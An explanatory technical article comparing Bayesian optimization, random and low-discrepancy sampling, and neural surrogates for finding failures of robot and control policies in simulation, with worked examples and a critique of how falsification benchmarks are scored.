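# Bayesian Optimization Versus Random Sampling for Finding Robot Policy Failures in Simulation

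## What are the methods being compared?

A robot's policy, or controller, is the program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers usually run it in a simulator before they let it act in the world, because a simulated crash costs only computing time and because they can set the conditions themselves: where an obstacle stands, how slippery the floor is, how bright the light. Falsification is the search for a simulated condition under which the system violates a stated requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate it from two neighbouring jobs, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur, and also from formal verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists. Falsification asks for less. One reproducible failure will do, and it gives the engineers something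 to debug. ("Cyber-physical system", a phrase all over this literature, means software that interacts with a physical system over time, so it takes in robots, cars and aircraft alike.)

The simplest way to look for failures is to sample conditions at random and simulate the policy under them. The best-known alternative is Bayesian optimization (BO), which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. Realistic simulations are slow, so researchers compare the two methods on a fixed simulation budget, which is the number of simulator runs a method may use, including any needed to start its model. The published results are less one-sided than one would expect given that only BO learns from earlier runs, and much of the reason is how the methods work.

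### The falsification problem

The environment parameters are the numbers that define one test. The list of them is w, and their count is the dimension d. Each parameter has an allowed range, and together the ranges form a d-dimensional box W. The simulator runs the policy under w and returns a trajectory, the record of what happened at each moment. From the trajectory, the tester computes the safety margin φ(w), a number that is positive if the requirement held and negative if it failed. The falsifier looks for a w in W with φ(w) < 0. It treats the policy and the simulator as a black box, which means it can run them but has no access to their equations or gradients.

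Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use a case small enough to write out in full. A car on a straight road must stop before it reaches an obstacle. It starts at position x = 0 with a speed of 3 m/s, and the obstacle stands at 5 m. The controller sets the acceleration, within limits of −3 and 3. It does not have the obstacle's true position. At each of 100 time steps it receives a sensor reading xₛ(t), which may lie anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m, and it computes the acceleration as a fixed weighted sum of the apparent gap x(t) − xₛ(t) and the speed v(t). The environment parameters are the sensor readings:

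w = (xₛ(1), …, xₛ(100)), each entry in [4.5, 5.5], so d = 100

and the margin is the closest approach to the obstacle:

φ(w) = minimum over t of (5 − x(t))

If the car stops at 4.8 m, the margin is 0.2. If it reaches 5.1 m, the margin is −0.1, which means a collision, and the 100 readings that led to the collision are the counterexample.

At full braking the car needs only 1.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, so the danger comes from the sensor readings. A rule of this kind steers the car towards the reported position, and readings that are too high can pull it past the real one. The tester's choice of parameters also matters a lot, because with a single constant sensor error, d would be 1 and anyone could sweep through the values by hand. Ghosh and colleagues give each reading its own error, which is closer to a noisy sensor and makes the search space a 100-dimensional box.

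Many requirements have several clauses, which a standard recipe combines into one number. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" becomes a maximum, "not" flips the sign, and "at all times" becomes a minimum over the trajectory. Much of the literature calls the result "robustness". Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. Equivalently, the battery must be above 30% or the height below 3 m, so the margin at any moment is the larger of (battery − 0.3) and (3 − height). With the battery at 20% and the quadcopter at 4 m, the two terms are −0.1 and −1, so the margin is −0.1.

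The example also shows a drawback of this calculation, which compares a battery fraction with a number of metres and drops the metre of excess height from the result. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the margin, and that rescaling them requires ranges the tester may not know in advance. The minimum and maximum also put kinks in the margin where it switches from one clause to another. None of this affects random sampling, which uses only the margin's sign. Until the first failure is found, a method that steers by the margin has only the differences between passes to guide it, such as a near miss at 0.02 versus a comfortable pass at 2.0.

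### Samplers that ignore past results

Uniform random sampling draws each test independently, with every value in the parameter ranges equally likely. For the car, each run takes 100 draws between 4.5 and 5.5. The method has no settings to tune, tests can run in parallel on any number of machines, and the tester can stop at any point.

The known flaw of random sampling is uneven coverage, because independent points cluster and leave gaps. If a tester runs 100 uniform tests, a region with a tenth of the box's volume will receive ten on average, with a standard deviation of three, so counts of seven or thirteen are common. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to measure the unevenness. The discrepancy of a region is the share of the tests that fall in it minus its share of the volume, and the star discrepancy is the largest such value over all regions. Dispersion is the radius of the largest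 ball that contains no test. Dispersion has the more direct meaning for falsification, because every test can miss a group of failures small enough to fit inside that ball.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads tests evenly across each parameter's range. To place n tests, the sampler divides each range into n equal slices, puts exactly one test in each slice, and pairs the slices of different parameters at random. With four tests and two parameters, this gives a four-by-four grid with one test in every row and every column. Combinations of parameters may still be covered unevenly, since all four tests could land on the diagonal. The tester must also fix n beforehand. In falsification, Latin hypercube sampling often provides the initial tests for a more sophisticated method, and *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way.

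Low-discrepancy sampling follows a fixed sequence that fills the box of parameter values more evenly than random points do. The simplest, the Van der Corput sequence, covers one parameter. Each test's value is its number written in binary, with the digits reversed and placed after the point. Tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001 in binary, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new value falls in a gap left by earlier ones. The Halton sequence extends this method to more parameters by giving each its own prime base, starting with 2, 3 and 5. With two parameters it begins (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9), (1/8, 4/9).

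The Halton sequence works less well when there are many parameters. The hundredth prime is 541, so the hundredth parameter starts at 1/541 of its range and climbs by 1/541 with each test. On the car problem, 250 runs of a plain Halton sequence would never set the last sensor reading above about 4.96 m, which is short of the obstacle's actual position. Software often scrambles the digits to fix this. The Sobol sequence avoids large bases by using binary for every parameter. It combines the digits with a different set of carefully chosen constants for each parameter, so all parameters visit the same fractions but in different orders.

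Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) write in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* that even coverage improves a tester's chance of finding counterexamples quickly and makes those found more varied. They used a Halton sequence to look for road pictures that a car detector would misread, varying 14 parameters such as the background, the position of the cars and the brightness.

Corner-random sampling, which the literature calls HCR, alternates between testing a random corner of the box, where every parameter takes its lowest or highest allowed value, and testing a uniform random point. The idea comes from experience with control benchmarks. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) recount in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* that the best performer in an earlier comparison of optimizers, a program named SNOBFIT, often tried the extremes of the parameter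 ranges when the margin didn't indicate which direction to search. Extreme values falsified many of the benchmarks. In the car example, a sensor that reads 5.5 m at every step is a corner and obviously dangerous, but corners become harder to search as parameters are added. Two parameters have 4 corners, ten have 1,024, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. With a hundred readings, a randomly chosen corner will have roughly half of them low, so the sampler has no realistic chance of hitting the one where they are all high.

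None of these samplers uses the results of earlier tests, so a tester could list every test before running the first.

### How Bayesian optimization chooses a test

BO chooses most tests using a surrogate rather than at random. The surrogate is a fast model that predicts the outcomes of new tests from past simulations. It is usually a Gaussian process (GP), which gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty at every point of the box.

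A GP starts from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the margins of two tests should correlate. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(w, w′) = exp(−|w − w′|² / 2ℓ²)

Two identical tests have a correlation of 1, and the correlation falls towards 0 as the tests move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. In practice the software estimates ℓ from the runs. Pedrielli and colleagues allow a different rate for each parameter, because the margin may change sharply with friction and hardly at all with lighting.

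Suppose the tester has run n tests and collected their margins in a list yₙ. With a prior mean of zero, Ghosh and colleagues write the GP's posterior mean and variance at a new test w as:

mₙ(w) = kₙ(w) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

sₙ²(w) = k(w, w) − kₙ(w) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(w)ᵀ

Here kₙ(w) is the row of correlations between the new test and each past one, Kₙ is the table of correlations among the past tests, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measured margin, which is zero if repeating a test in the simulator always gives the same result. The prediction mₙ(w) is a weighted sum of past margins. The variance starts at its prior value k(w, w) and shrinks more the more closely past tests surround the new one. The margins do not appear in the second formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tests were and not on their outcomes.

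An acquisition function then turns the prediction and the uncertainty into a choice. The lower confidence bound is the easiest to read:

LCB(w) = m(w) − √β · s(w)

Bayesian optimization runs the next test where this lower bound on the margin is lowest, which is where the margin could plausibly be worst. The bound can be low because the model predicts a low margin there (exploitation) or because its prediction is very uncertain (exploration). √β sets how much weight uncertainty gets relative to the predicted margin.

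Expected improvement asks a different question. Let b be the lowest margin so far. How far below b would a run at w fall on average, if any result above b counts as zero? For a GP the answer has a closed form:

EI(w) = (b − m(w)) Φ(z) + s(w) φ₀(z), with z = (b − m(w)) / s(w)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and φ₀ is its density. The next test goes where EI is highest. The textbook by Garnett (2022) treats both rules among the common ones, along with probability of improvement, which scores only the chance of beating b, and Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the GP and tests the point where that function is best.

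All of these rules come from optimization, which has a slightly different goal from falsification. An optimizer looks for the single lowest margin, while a tester, as Pedrielli and colleagues point out, wants to find any failing test, however mild the failure. Once expected improvement has found a margin of −0.1, it rewards only margins below −0.1, so it gives no credit for a second failure elsewhere in the search space that is no more severe. Ramezani and colleagues address this with an adjusted probability of improvement that puts more weight on failure events.

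The whole procedure is a short loop:

1. Run a few initial tests, from a Latin hypercube or uniform random draws, and record their margins.
2. Fit the GP to all the margins so far.
3. Search the box for the point with the best acquisition value. This takes no simulation, only many cheap evaluations of the formulas above.
4. Run the simulator at that point and compute the margin.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until a failure appears or the budget runs out.

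Step 3 is itself an optimization problem, and it is not trivial in a 100-dimensional box. Ghosh and colleagues draw many candidate points at random and improve each with a gradient method, which is possible because the GP, unlike the simulator, has gradients. A local form of BO searches only within a trust region, a small box around the best test so far.

### One step by hand

Suppose a simulation has a single parameter w between 0 and 1. The GP has a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ = 0.2, and there is no noise. The tester has made one run, at w = 0.2, and the policy passed comfortably with a margin of 0.5. Should the next run be at 0.3 or at 0.9?

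With one observation, the matrix Kₙ is the number 1, and the formulas simplify to m(w) = 0.5k and s²(w) = 1 − k², where k is the correlation between w and 0.2.

| Quantity | w = 0.3 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the observed test | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correlation k | exp(−0.125) = 0.882 | exp(−6.125) = 0.002 |
| Posterior mean | 0.441 | 0.001 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.470 | 1.000 |
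| Lower confidence bound, with √β = 2 | 0.441 − 0.941 = −0.50 | 0.001 − 2.000 = −2.00 |
| Expected improvement, with b = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The bound is far lower at 0.9 than at 0.3, so BO tests 0.9 first. Expected improvement would also select 0.9. There is no information about 0.9, whereas the pass at 0.2 makes a bad result at 0.3 rather unlikely.

Now suppose the run at 0.9 also passes, with a margin of 0.1. The third run goes to roughly 0.55, halfway between the two tests, rather than near 0.9, because the bound is about −1.77 at 0.55 and only about −0.85 at 0.8. The difference between a margin of 0.5 and one of 0.1 starts to affect the choice only after the gaps have filled. In its first steps, BO with these settings therefore behaves much like a sampler that spreads its points evenly, and a box with many parameters has many gaps to fill.

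The lower bound can also be used to rule out failure, if it is above zero everywhere in the box. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this conclusion holds with high probability, provided that the kernel's assumptions about the margin hold and β is large enough. Random sampling can put a limit on how common failures are, but it can never establish that none exist. Ruling out failure across the whole box takes many runs, however. In the worked example, with √β = 2, the one passing run rules out failure only within about 0.05 of w = 0.2.

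### Evolutionary search and neural surrogates

Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests and produces new ones by mutating and recombining those nearest to failure. In a typical genetic algorithm for control systems, as described by Corso and colleagues, each test is a list of numbers, and tests with lower margins are more likely to become parents. The algorithm creates a child by splicing sections of two parents' lists or averaging the lists, then mutates some entries at random. On the car problem, if one parent has high sensor readings in the first half of the run and another has them in the second half, splicing could produce a child with high readings throughout. A related method, CMA-ES, draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes that distribution towards the better tests. Evolutionary search builds no model of the margin, so producing each generation takes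 little compute, and the simulator can run the tests in parallel. It isn't guaranteed to converge and relies largely on rules of thumb, but Corso and colleagues note that it can work well in very large parameter spaces.

A neural surrogate is a neural network that predicts from the environment parameters whether a test will fail. The tester trains it on past tests with known outcomes, uses it to score a large number of candidate tests, and runs only those with the highest predicted chance of failure in the simulator. A GP has to solve a system of equations with one row for every past run, which becomes slow after some thousands of runs, while a network can handle far more data. However, a network needs many examples before its predictions are useful, and some of them must be failures, which are scarce. If those examples have to come from the same simulation budget, the network uses more of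 it before it can guide the search than a GP, which can start from a dozen initial runs. For a trained agent, the tester can instead take the examples from the agent's training log.

### What each method takes for granted

Each family needs something different from the problem before it can do better than guesswork.

| Family | What it uses from past runs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random, Latin hypercube, low-discrepancy | Nothing | Nothing; a verdict of pass or fail is enough |
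| Corner-random | Nothing | Nothing about the margin, but it gains only if failures lie at extreme values |
| Evolutionary search | The ranking of tests by margin | A useful margin: tests with lower margins lead towards failures |
| BO with a GP | The margins and the distances between tests | A smooth margin: nearby tests have similar margins |
| Neural surrogate | Outcomes of past tests | A stock of past outcomes that includes failures |

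Smoothness is the assumption that real requirements violate most readily. Ramezani and colleagues note that in practical falsification the margin can be constant over large regions or can jump, and that ordinary BO then struggles to learn anything credible from it. Researchers have tried to work around this by changing what the GP fits. Ghosh and colleagues fit a separate GP to each clause of a requirement and apply the minimum and maximum afterwards, so no single model has to reproduce the kinks these operations create. Pedrielli and colleagues divide the box into smaller boxes and fit a separate GP in each, so the margin needs to be continuous only locally.

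A flat margin is harder to work around. Suppose the tester of the car recorded only +1 for a safe stop and −1 for a collision. Every test would score +1 until the first collision. An evolutionary search could not rank one parent above another, so it would wander at random. A GP would predict about the same margin everywhere, so only its uncertainty would vary, and the lower confidence bound would place each new test where earlier ones were sparsest. That is still a reasonable way to look for a failure, but a Sobol sequence does much the same thing without fitting a model.

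## What does random sampling find on its own, and what counts as beating it?

The performance of uniform random sampling depends only on the base failure rate p, the share of uniformly sampled tests that fail. Anyone who knows p can calculate how many failures random sampling should find in a given number of tests. That number is the baseline for every other method, and p also limits how far any method can beat it.

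### What to expect from n random runs

Each uniform random test fails with probability p, independently of the others, so n runs contain np failures on average. One run passes with probability 1 − p and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which leaves this chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing a failure needs (1 − p)ⁿ to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p for small p.

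Suppose each random test fails with probability p, and let T be the average number of runs up to and including the first failure. The tester always does one run, and with probability 1 − p it passes and the search starts over, so T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. If one test in a hundred fails, the first failure takes 100 runs on average, but a tester who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one failure should plan for about 300. A batch of 200 runs contains two failures on average and at least one failure 87% of the time.

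The 3/p rule also gives an upper bound on the base failure rate p. If n random runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 runs.

None of these formulas contains d, the number of environment parameters. If a tester adds twenty parameters that have no effect on the policy, p stays the same and random sampling does exactly as well as before. It gets worse only if the extra parameters make failures a smaller share of the box.

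The base failure rate p is not a real-world crash rate. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure using a model of how likely each condition is in operation, whereas p counts a rare combination of ice and glare as much as a dry afternoon. They also warn that random search can become intractable when failures are rare. If p is one in a million, the 3/p rule requires three million simulations.

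### The ceiling on any method's gain

If a randomly sampled run fails with probability p, random sampling finds Bp failures on average in B runs. No method can find more than B failures in those runs, so the gain over random, measured as the ratio of failures found, cannot exceed B / (Bp) = 1/p.

| Base failure rate p | Random: average failures in 200 runs | Random: chance of at least one in 200 runs | Runs for 95% confidence of one | Ceiling on the gain |
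|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | nearly 100% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | nearly 100% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If half of all random tests fail, even a perfect falsifier can only double what random sampling finds. A gain of 1.8 would be excellent there but unimpressive at a failure rate (p) of 0.1%, so a reported gain means little without p. The average gain cannot exceed 1/p, so readers can check a published claim of a 50-fold average gain by confirming that p is 2% or less. A single comparison can exceed this limit, since random sampling may happen to find no failures, making the ratio infinite.

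The same ceiling applies to the average number of runs to the first failure, because random sampling needs 1/p runs on average and even a perfect method needs one. The chance of finding at least one failure has much less room to improve. At p = 1% and a budget of 200 runs, random sampling already finds at least one 87% of the time, so a perfect method can raise that chance by a factor of only 1.15, even though it could find 100 times as many failures.

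### What a surrogate adds after its starting runs

Suppose a surrogate-based method spends its first m runs on uniform random tests, and that a share q of the tests it chooses afterwards fail. Call q the hit rate. On a budget of B runs, the expected number of failures is:

mp + (B − m)q

This simplification is good enough to show what matters, although a real hit rate changes as the surrogate learns and as the search moves between regions.

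As an example, suppose the budget is 200 runs and the first 40 are random. If p = 1% and the surrogate reaches a hit rate of 20% on the remaining runs, the method finds 0.4 + 32, or about 32 failures, against 2 for random sampling. If p = 50% and the surrogate reaches 90%, the method finds 20 + 144 = 164 failures, against 100. The surrogate's hit rate is much higher in the second case, but the method finds only 1.6 times as many failures as random sampling, compared with 16 times as many in the first.

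The starting runs find failures at the same rate as random sampling, so in this model the method finds more failures overall whenever q is greater than p, however large m is. The starting runs do lower the maximum gain. At p = 1%, if every run after the 40 starting runs found a failure, the method would find about 160 failures, which is 80 times as many as random sampling rather than 100 times.

A 20% hit rate is hard to reach because the surrogate often starts choosing tests with no failures in its data. With p = 1%, the chance that 40 random runs contain no failure is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. In that case, the surrogate has to predict where the failures are from the margins of passing runs alone. That can work if near misses surround the failures, but not if the margin is flat.

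In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a GP to pass/fail outcomes rather than a margin. One of their three acquisition functions selects points where the outcome is uncertain and that are likely to occur in operation, regardless of whether the GP predicts failure there, so it can guide the search before any failure has been found.

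At p = 50%, the surrogate's 40 starting runs contain about 20 failures, which is plenty to learn from, but random sampling already finds failures so often that there is little room to improve on it.

### Five ways to keep score

Researchers have used at least five measures to decide which method won, and random sampling scores differently on each.

| Measure | Random sampling's score | What it leaves out |
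|---|---|---|
| Success rate: share of repeated searches that find a failure within B runs | 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ | How quickly the failure came, and any later ones |
| Runs to the first failure | 1/p on average | Everything after the first failure |
| Number of failures in B runs | Bp on average | Whether the failures differ |
| Worst margin found | Depends on how the margins are distributed, so p alone does not give it | How common failures are |
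| Accuracy of the estimated failure rate | Standard error √(p(1 − p)/B) | How many failures the search turned up |

The first three measures have a longer history in software testing. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives the same formulas for random tests under the names P-measure, F-measure and E-measure. *VPP-ART* (2021) recommends the success rate or the number of failures when the number of tests is fixed, and the number of runs to the first failure when testing stops at that failure. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), which covers methods that spread random tests more evenly, found that 73% of 131 experimental studies used runs to the first failure and only one counted failures. Because many failures may be near-copies of one, *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) scores the diversity of the failing tests separately.

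The choice of measure can change which method comes out ahead. Suppose 3% of tests fail and the budget is 100 runs. Random sampling finds three failures on average, and 95% of searches find at least one. Suppose a BO method finds a cluster of failures in half of its searches and collects 60 there, but in the other half gets stuck at a local minimum of the margin where the policy doesn't fail, and finds none. It averages 30 failures, a tenfold gain over random sampling, but its success rate is only 50%. A tester who wants a large set of failures for retraining the policy would do better with the BO method, while someone who can run only one search and needs to know whether the policy can fail at all would do better with random sampling.

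Comparing methods by their worst margin favours optimizers, because they are designed to search for it. If random sampling finds ten collisions that each overshoot by 0.1 m and BO finds one that overshoots by 0.5 m, BO scores better on this measure despite finding fewer collisions.

Estimating the failure rate p accurately is a different goal from finding failures. A surrogate model used for this purpose has to map the boundary of the failure region, and about half the tests placed on that boundary will pass. A method that tests deep inside the region will find more failures but provide less information about the region's size. Random sampling also gives an imprecise estimate when p = 1% and B = 200, because the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, or 70% of the failure rate itself.

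*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for the self-driving company Waymo that is meant both to find issues and to estimate the failure rate. Its GP-based sampler found 10 times as many issues as plain random sampling, and the variance of its failure-rate estimate was 15 times smaller. Random sampling would need about 15 times as many runs to match that variance, because the variance of a random estimate is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

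### Averages that leave out the failed searches

Researchers usually report a falsifier's success rate and its mean number of runs to the first failure. They normally calculate that mean from successful searches only. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) does this, as do the latest results from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition between falsification tools (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

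Peltomäki and Porres (2023) warn in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* that an ineffective method can get a low mean this way, and their results contain a clear case. They compare random sampling with OGAN, which trains two neural networks during the search, one to predict the margin and the other to produce tests that the first predicts will fail. In one benchmark, a simulated car's speed must not stay between 50 and 60 for the whole time from 10 to 30 seconds. Each method made 50 searches of up to 300 runs each.

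| | Random sampling | OGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Successful searches | 6 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Mean runs, successful searches only | 68 | 159 |
| All runs spent, divided by successes | about 2,270 | about 480 |

Random sampling looks more than twice as fast as OGAN by the mean, which counts only successful searches. The last row, calculated from the published figures, also includes failed searches, and by that measure random sampling needs nearly five times as much searching per success as OGAN.

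Averaging runs over only the successful searches can just as easily make random sampling look worse than it is. On a benchmark with five cars in a chain, Khandait and colleagues report that random sampling succeeded in 6 of 10 searches with a mean of 397 runs, while the tool ATheNA succeeded in 3 of 10 with a mean of 47. If the unsuccessful searches all used their full 1,500 runs, random sampling took about 1,400 runs per success and ATheNA about 3,500.

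For random sampling, the mean number of runs over successful searches depends more on the budget than on the problem. When failures are rare, a successful search is about equally likely to find one at any point, so the mean is close to half the budget whatever p is. Peltomäki and Porres's results fit this pattern. On five benchmarks where random sampling succeeded in 16% to 50% of its searches, the mean was always between 113 and 159 runs out of 300. The benchmark with the 50% success rate was the easiest of the five but had the highest mean.

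Peltomäki and Porres propose survival curves instead, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. The curve shows the share of searches that have not found a failure after t runs. For random sampling, it should follow (1 − p)ᵗ. Searches that run out of budget stay in the data as having found no failure by then, so the curve ends at one minus the success rate. It therefore shows both how quickly searches find failures and how often they succeed.

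### Too few repetitions

If each random run has a small probability p of failing, the number of runs to the first failure has a standard deviation of about 1/p, as large as its mean. If two identical random samplers each make ten searches, their average run counts will differ by a factor of 2.5 or more about one time in twenty. With fifty searches each, that factor falls to 1.5.

The standard at ARCH-COMP is ten searches per benchmark. Peltomäki and Porres calculated confidence intervals for the 2023 competition, and a method that succeeded in 7 of 10 searches had a 95% interval from 42% to 93%. Many published differences between falsifiers would fit inside that range. Peltomäki and Porres's own comparison with random sampling uses fifty searches per benchmark and the same random seeds for both methods, so the first 75 runs of each search are identical and cannot favour either method.

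### Runs and knowledge outside the budget

Comparing methods on equal budgets is fair only if each budget counts every simulation the method uses, including those run before the search begins. OGAN's budget of 300 runs includes its 75 starting runs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a method that first trains a neural network on simulated trajectories. Peltomäki and Porres list it at 1.5 and 3 runs on two ARCH-COMP benchmarks, with success rates of 20% and 10%, and mark it as using precollected data, which those run counts leave out.

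Training a network adds fewer runs to each search when the network serves more requirements. A network trained on 1,000 runs adds 20 runs per search if it serves 50 requirements, but all 1,000 if it serves only one. Kundu and colleagues draw their training inputs at random, so their training set is itself a random search. At a failure rate of p = 1%, 1,000 such runs would already contain about ten failures.

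Tuning also takes simulations, and a tester with a new policy would have to run them. Kundu and colleagues enlarged their networks by trial and error until the success rate on a fixed set of falsification problems was satisfactory. For ARCH-COMP 2026, the same team also used trial and error to choose the size of the starting dataset for a related tool, looking for the smallest that still led to a failure.

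Some tools also start with knowledge that isn't reflected in the number of runs. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each benchmark model and wrote a separate guiding score for every requirement. Another entrant, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose tests. Its prompts keep the benchmarks' original signal names, so GPT-5 can draw on anything it learned in training about these widely published benchmarks. Both approaches may be sensible in practice, but their results don't show how a surrogate compares with random sampling when both start without prior knowledge.

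### Benchmarks chosen because random sampling failed

Running random sampling first is a good way to find out how hard a benchmark is, and Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, includes a purely random sampler for that purpose. The trouble starts when researchers use the result to decide which benchmarks to report. Peltomäki and Porres left out nine as too easy, under the rule that random sampling had succeeded in more than half of 50 searches with 75 runs each. (At least one that should have met the rule stayed in. Random sampling found a failure there in every search, after 24 runs on average.)

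By the formula for at least one failure, a 50% chance of finding a failure in 75 runs corresponds to p = 0.9%. The rule therefore removes benchmarks whose ceiling is below about 110 and keeps those where a surrogate has the most room to improve on random sampling. Peltomäki and Porres state the rule openly, and easy benchmarks do little to distinguish two sophisticated methods. But the average gain over the remaining benchmarks will overstate what a tester should expect on a new policy, whose base failure rate could be anything. Later results on standard benchmarks differ a lot between the easy and hard groups.

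Choosing benchmarks because random search failed on them understates the random baseline if the same runs are also used to score it. When each run has a 1% chance of finding a failure, a random search of 100 runs finds none 37% of the time. Someone who keeps only the problems where that happened, and reports those searches as the baseline, will record a success rate of zero for a method that would succeed 63% of the time if run again.

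### The surrogate's own computing time

Counting only simulator runs ignores everything else, including the time spent refitting the surrogate and choosing the next test. On a benchmark that simulates a fighter jet avoiding the ground, Peltomäki and Porres found that one simulation takes 0.08 seconds, while OGAN trains for 1.2 seconds for each test it generates. An average OGAN search took 334 seconds, compared with 25 for random sampling. In 334 seconds, random sampling could have run about 4,000 tests instead of 300.

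More tests might not have helped random sampling in this case, since it found no failures in 50 searches totaling 15,000 runs, while OGAN succeeded in 36% of its searches. On a gearbox benchmark, OGAN took 269 seconds per search and random sampling took 92, but their success rates were nearly the same, at 88% and 86%. On a fuel-control benchmark, OGAN found failures so early that its searches took less time than random sampling's, at 193 seconds compared with 445.

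To convert a gain per run into a gain per hour, multiply it by the share of the method's time spent on simulation. For OGAN on the fighter jet that share is 7%, so it has to find more than 14 times as many failures per run as random sampling to match it per hour. If each simulation took a minute and the training time stayed the same, the share would be 98% and the correction would hardly matter. Fast simulators therefore favour random sampling, and a comparison on one doesn't show which method is better on a slow one.

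A time limit includes a method's own computing time as well as its simulations. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) reports the number of violations found in ten minutes, along with a success rate over 50 trials. ARCH-COMP counts only simulations, though its organizers say they want to bring back a column for the share of time spent simulating. The 2026 results give this share only for Part-X, where it ranges from 39% to 96%.

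## When does a Gaussian process beat random sampling on small simulated control tasks?

Small control tasks should suit BO well because they have few environment parameters, and a small change in those parameters usually causes a small change in the margin. In an early study, Ghosh and colleagues compared BO directly with uniform random sampling, mostly on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Their version of BO found more failures than random sampling on every task. BO with an ordinary GP did not beat random sampling on every task, and on one it did worse.

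### One Gaussian process for each clause

To keep kinks out of the surrogate, Ghosh and colleagues fit a GP to each clause instead of the combined margin. Suppose the requirement is "A, or both B and C", with the margin

φ(w) = max(μ₁(w), min(μ₂(w), μ₃(w)))

Each simulation gives a value for all three clauses, so the tester can fit three GPs to the same runs. Each GP has its own lower confidence bound lᵢ(w), and the bound for the whole requirement is

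l(w) = max(l₁(w), min(l₂(w), l₃(w)))

The method next tests the point w where the combined lower bound l(w) is lowest. If the three clauses' bounds at some point are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the combined bound is −0.1, so a failure there is still possible. As long as every clause's margin lies above its own bound, the combined margin lies above the combined bound, because a maximum or minimum never falls when one of its inputs rises.

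Ghosh and colleagues show the benefit on a problem with one parameter between 0 and 10:

φ(w) = max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65)

The lowest margin, about −0.06, is at w = 3.93, where the two curves cross and form a kink. BO began with five random tests and ran for 50 iterations, and the search was repeated 15 times. With separate GPs for the sine and the cosine, BO converged to the minimum in about 5 iterations every time. With a single GP, it took over 35 iterations and failed to converge there in 5 of the 15 searches.

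The demonstration didn't include random sampling, but its expected results can be calculated. The margin is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, so the probability p that a random test fails is 1.6%. Ten random tests would include at least one failure 15% of the time, and 55 would do so 58% of the time. BO with separate GPs needed only about ten runs in total, which is far better. BO with a single GP settled on the minimum in two-thirds of its 55-run searches. That isn't clearly better than random sampling, although settling on the minimum is harder than hitting one failing point.

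### A reaching arm and a car in a valley

Ghosh and colleagues then compared the methods on three simulated tasks and repeated each search ten times. They report the failure counts only as bar charts, so the table ranks the methods.

| Task | Parameters | Runs per search | Failures found | Mean worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 6 | 200 | Most with separate GPs; none in 3 of 10 random searches | Separate GPs −0.128, single GP −0.121 |
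| Mountain car, PPO controller | 5 | 200 | Separate GPs, then random, then single GP | Separate GPs −0.54, single GP −0.39, random −0.04 |
| Mountain car, DDPG controller | 5 | 200 | Separate GPs, then random and single GP about level | Not reported |
| Braking car | 100 | 250 | BO on all 100 parameters, then BO in a compressed space, then random | BO −0.0138, random −0.0067 |

The reaching arm and the mountain car come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. The arm has to move its tip to a target. The task's six parameters are the target's two coordinates and small disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. A run passes if the arm reaches the target or doesn't rotate unnecessarily. The controller was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

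Three of the ten random searches found no failure, which suggests a base failure rate of about 0.6%, though with only ten searches anything from 0.2% to 1.4% is plausible. At 0.6%, random sampling would find about one failure per search, and BO could find at most about 170 times as many. With separate GPs, the worst margin had a standard deviation of only 0.0006 between searches. The searches probably kept ending at the same failure, and some of the many failures they found may be near-copies of it.

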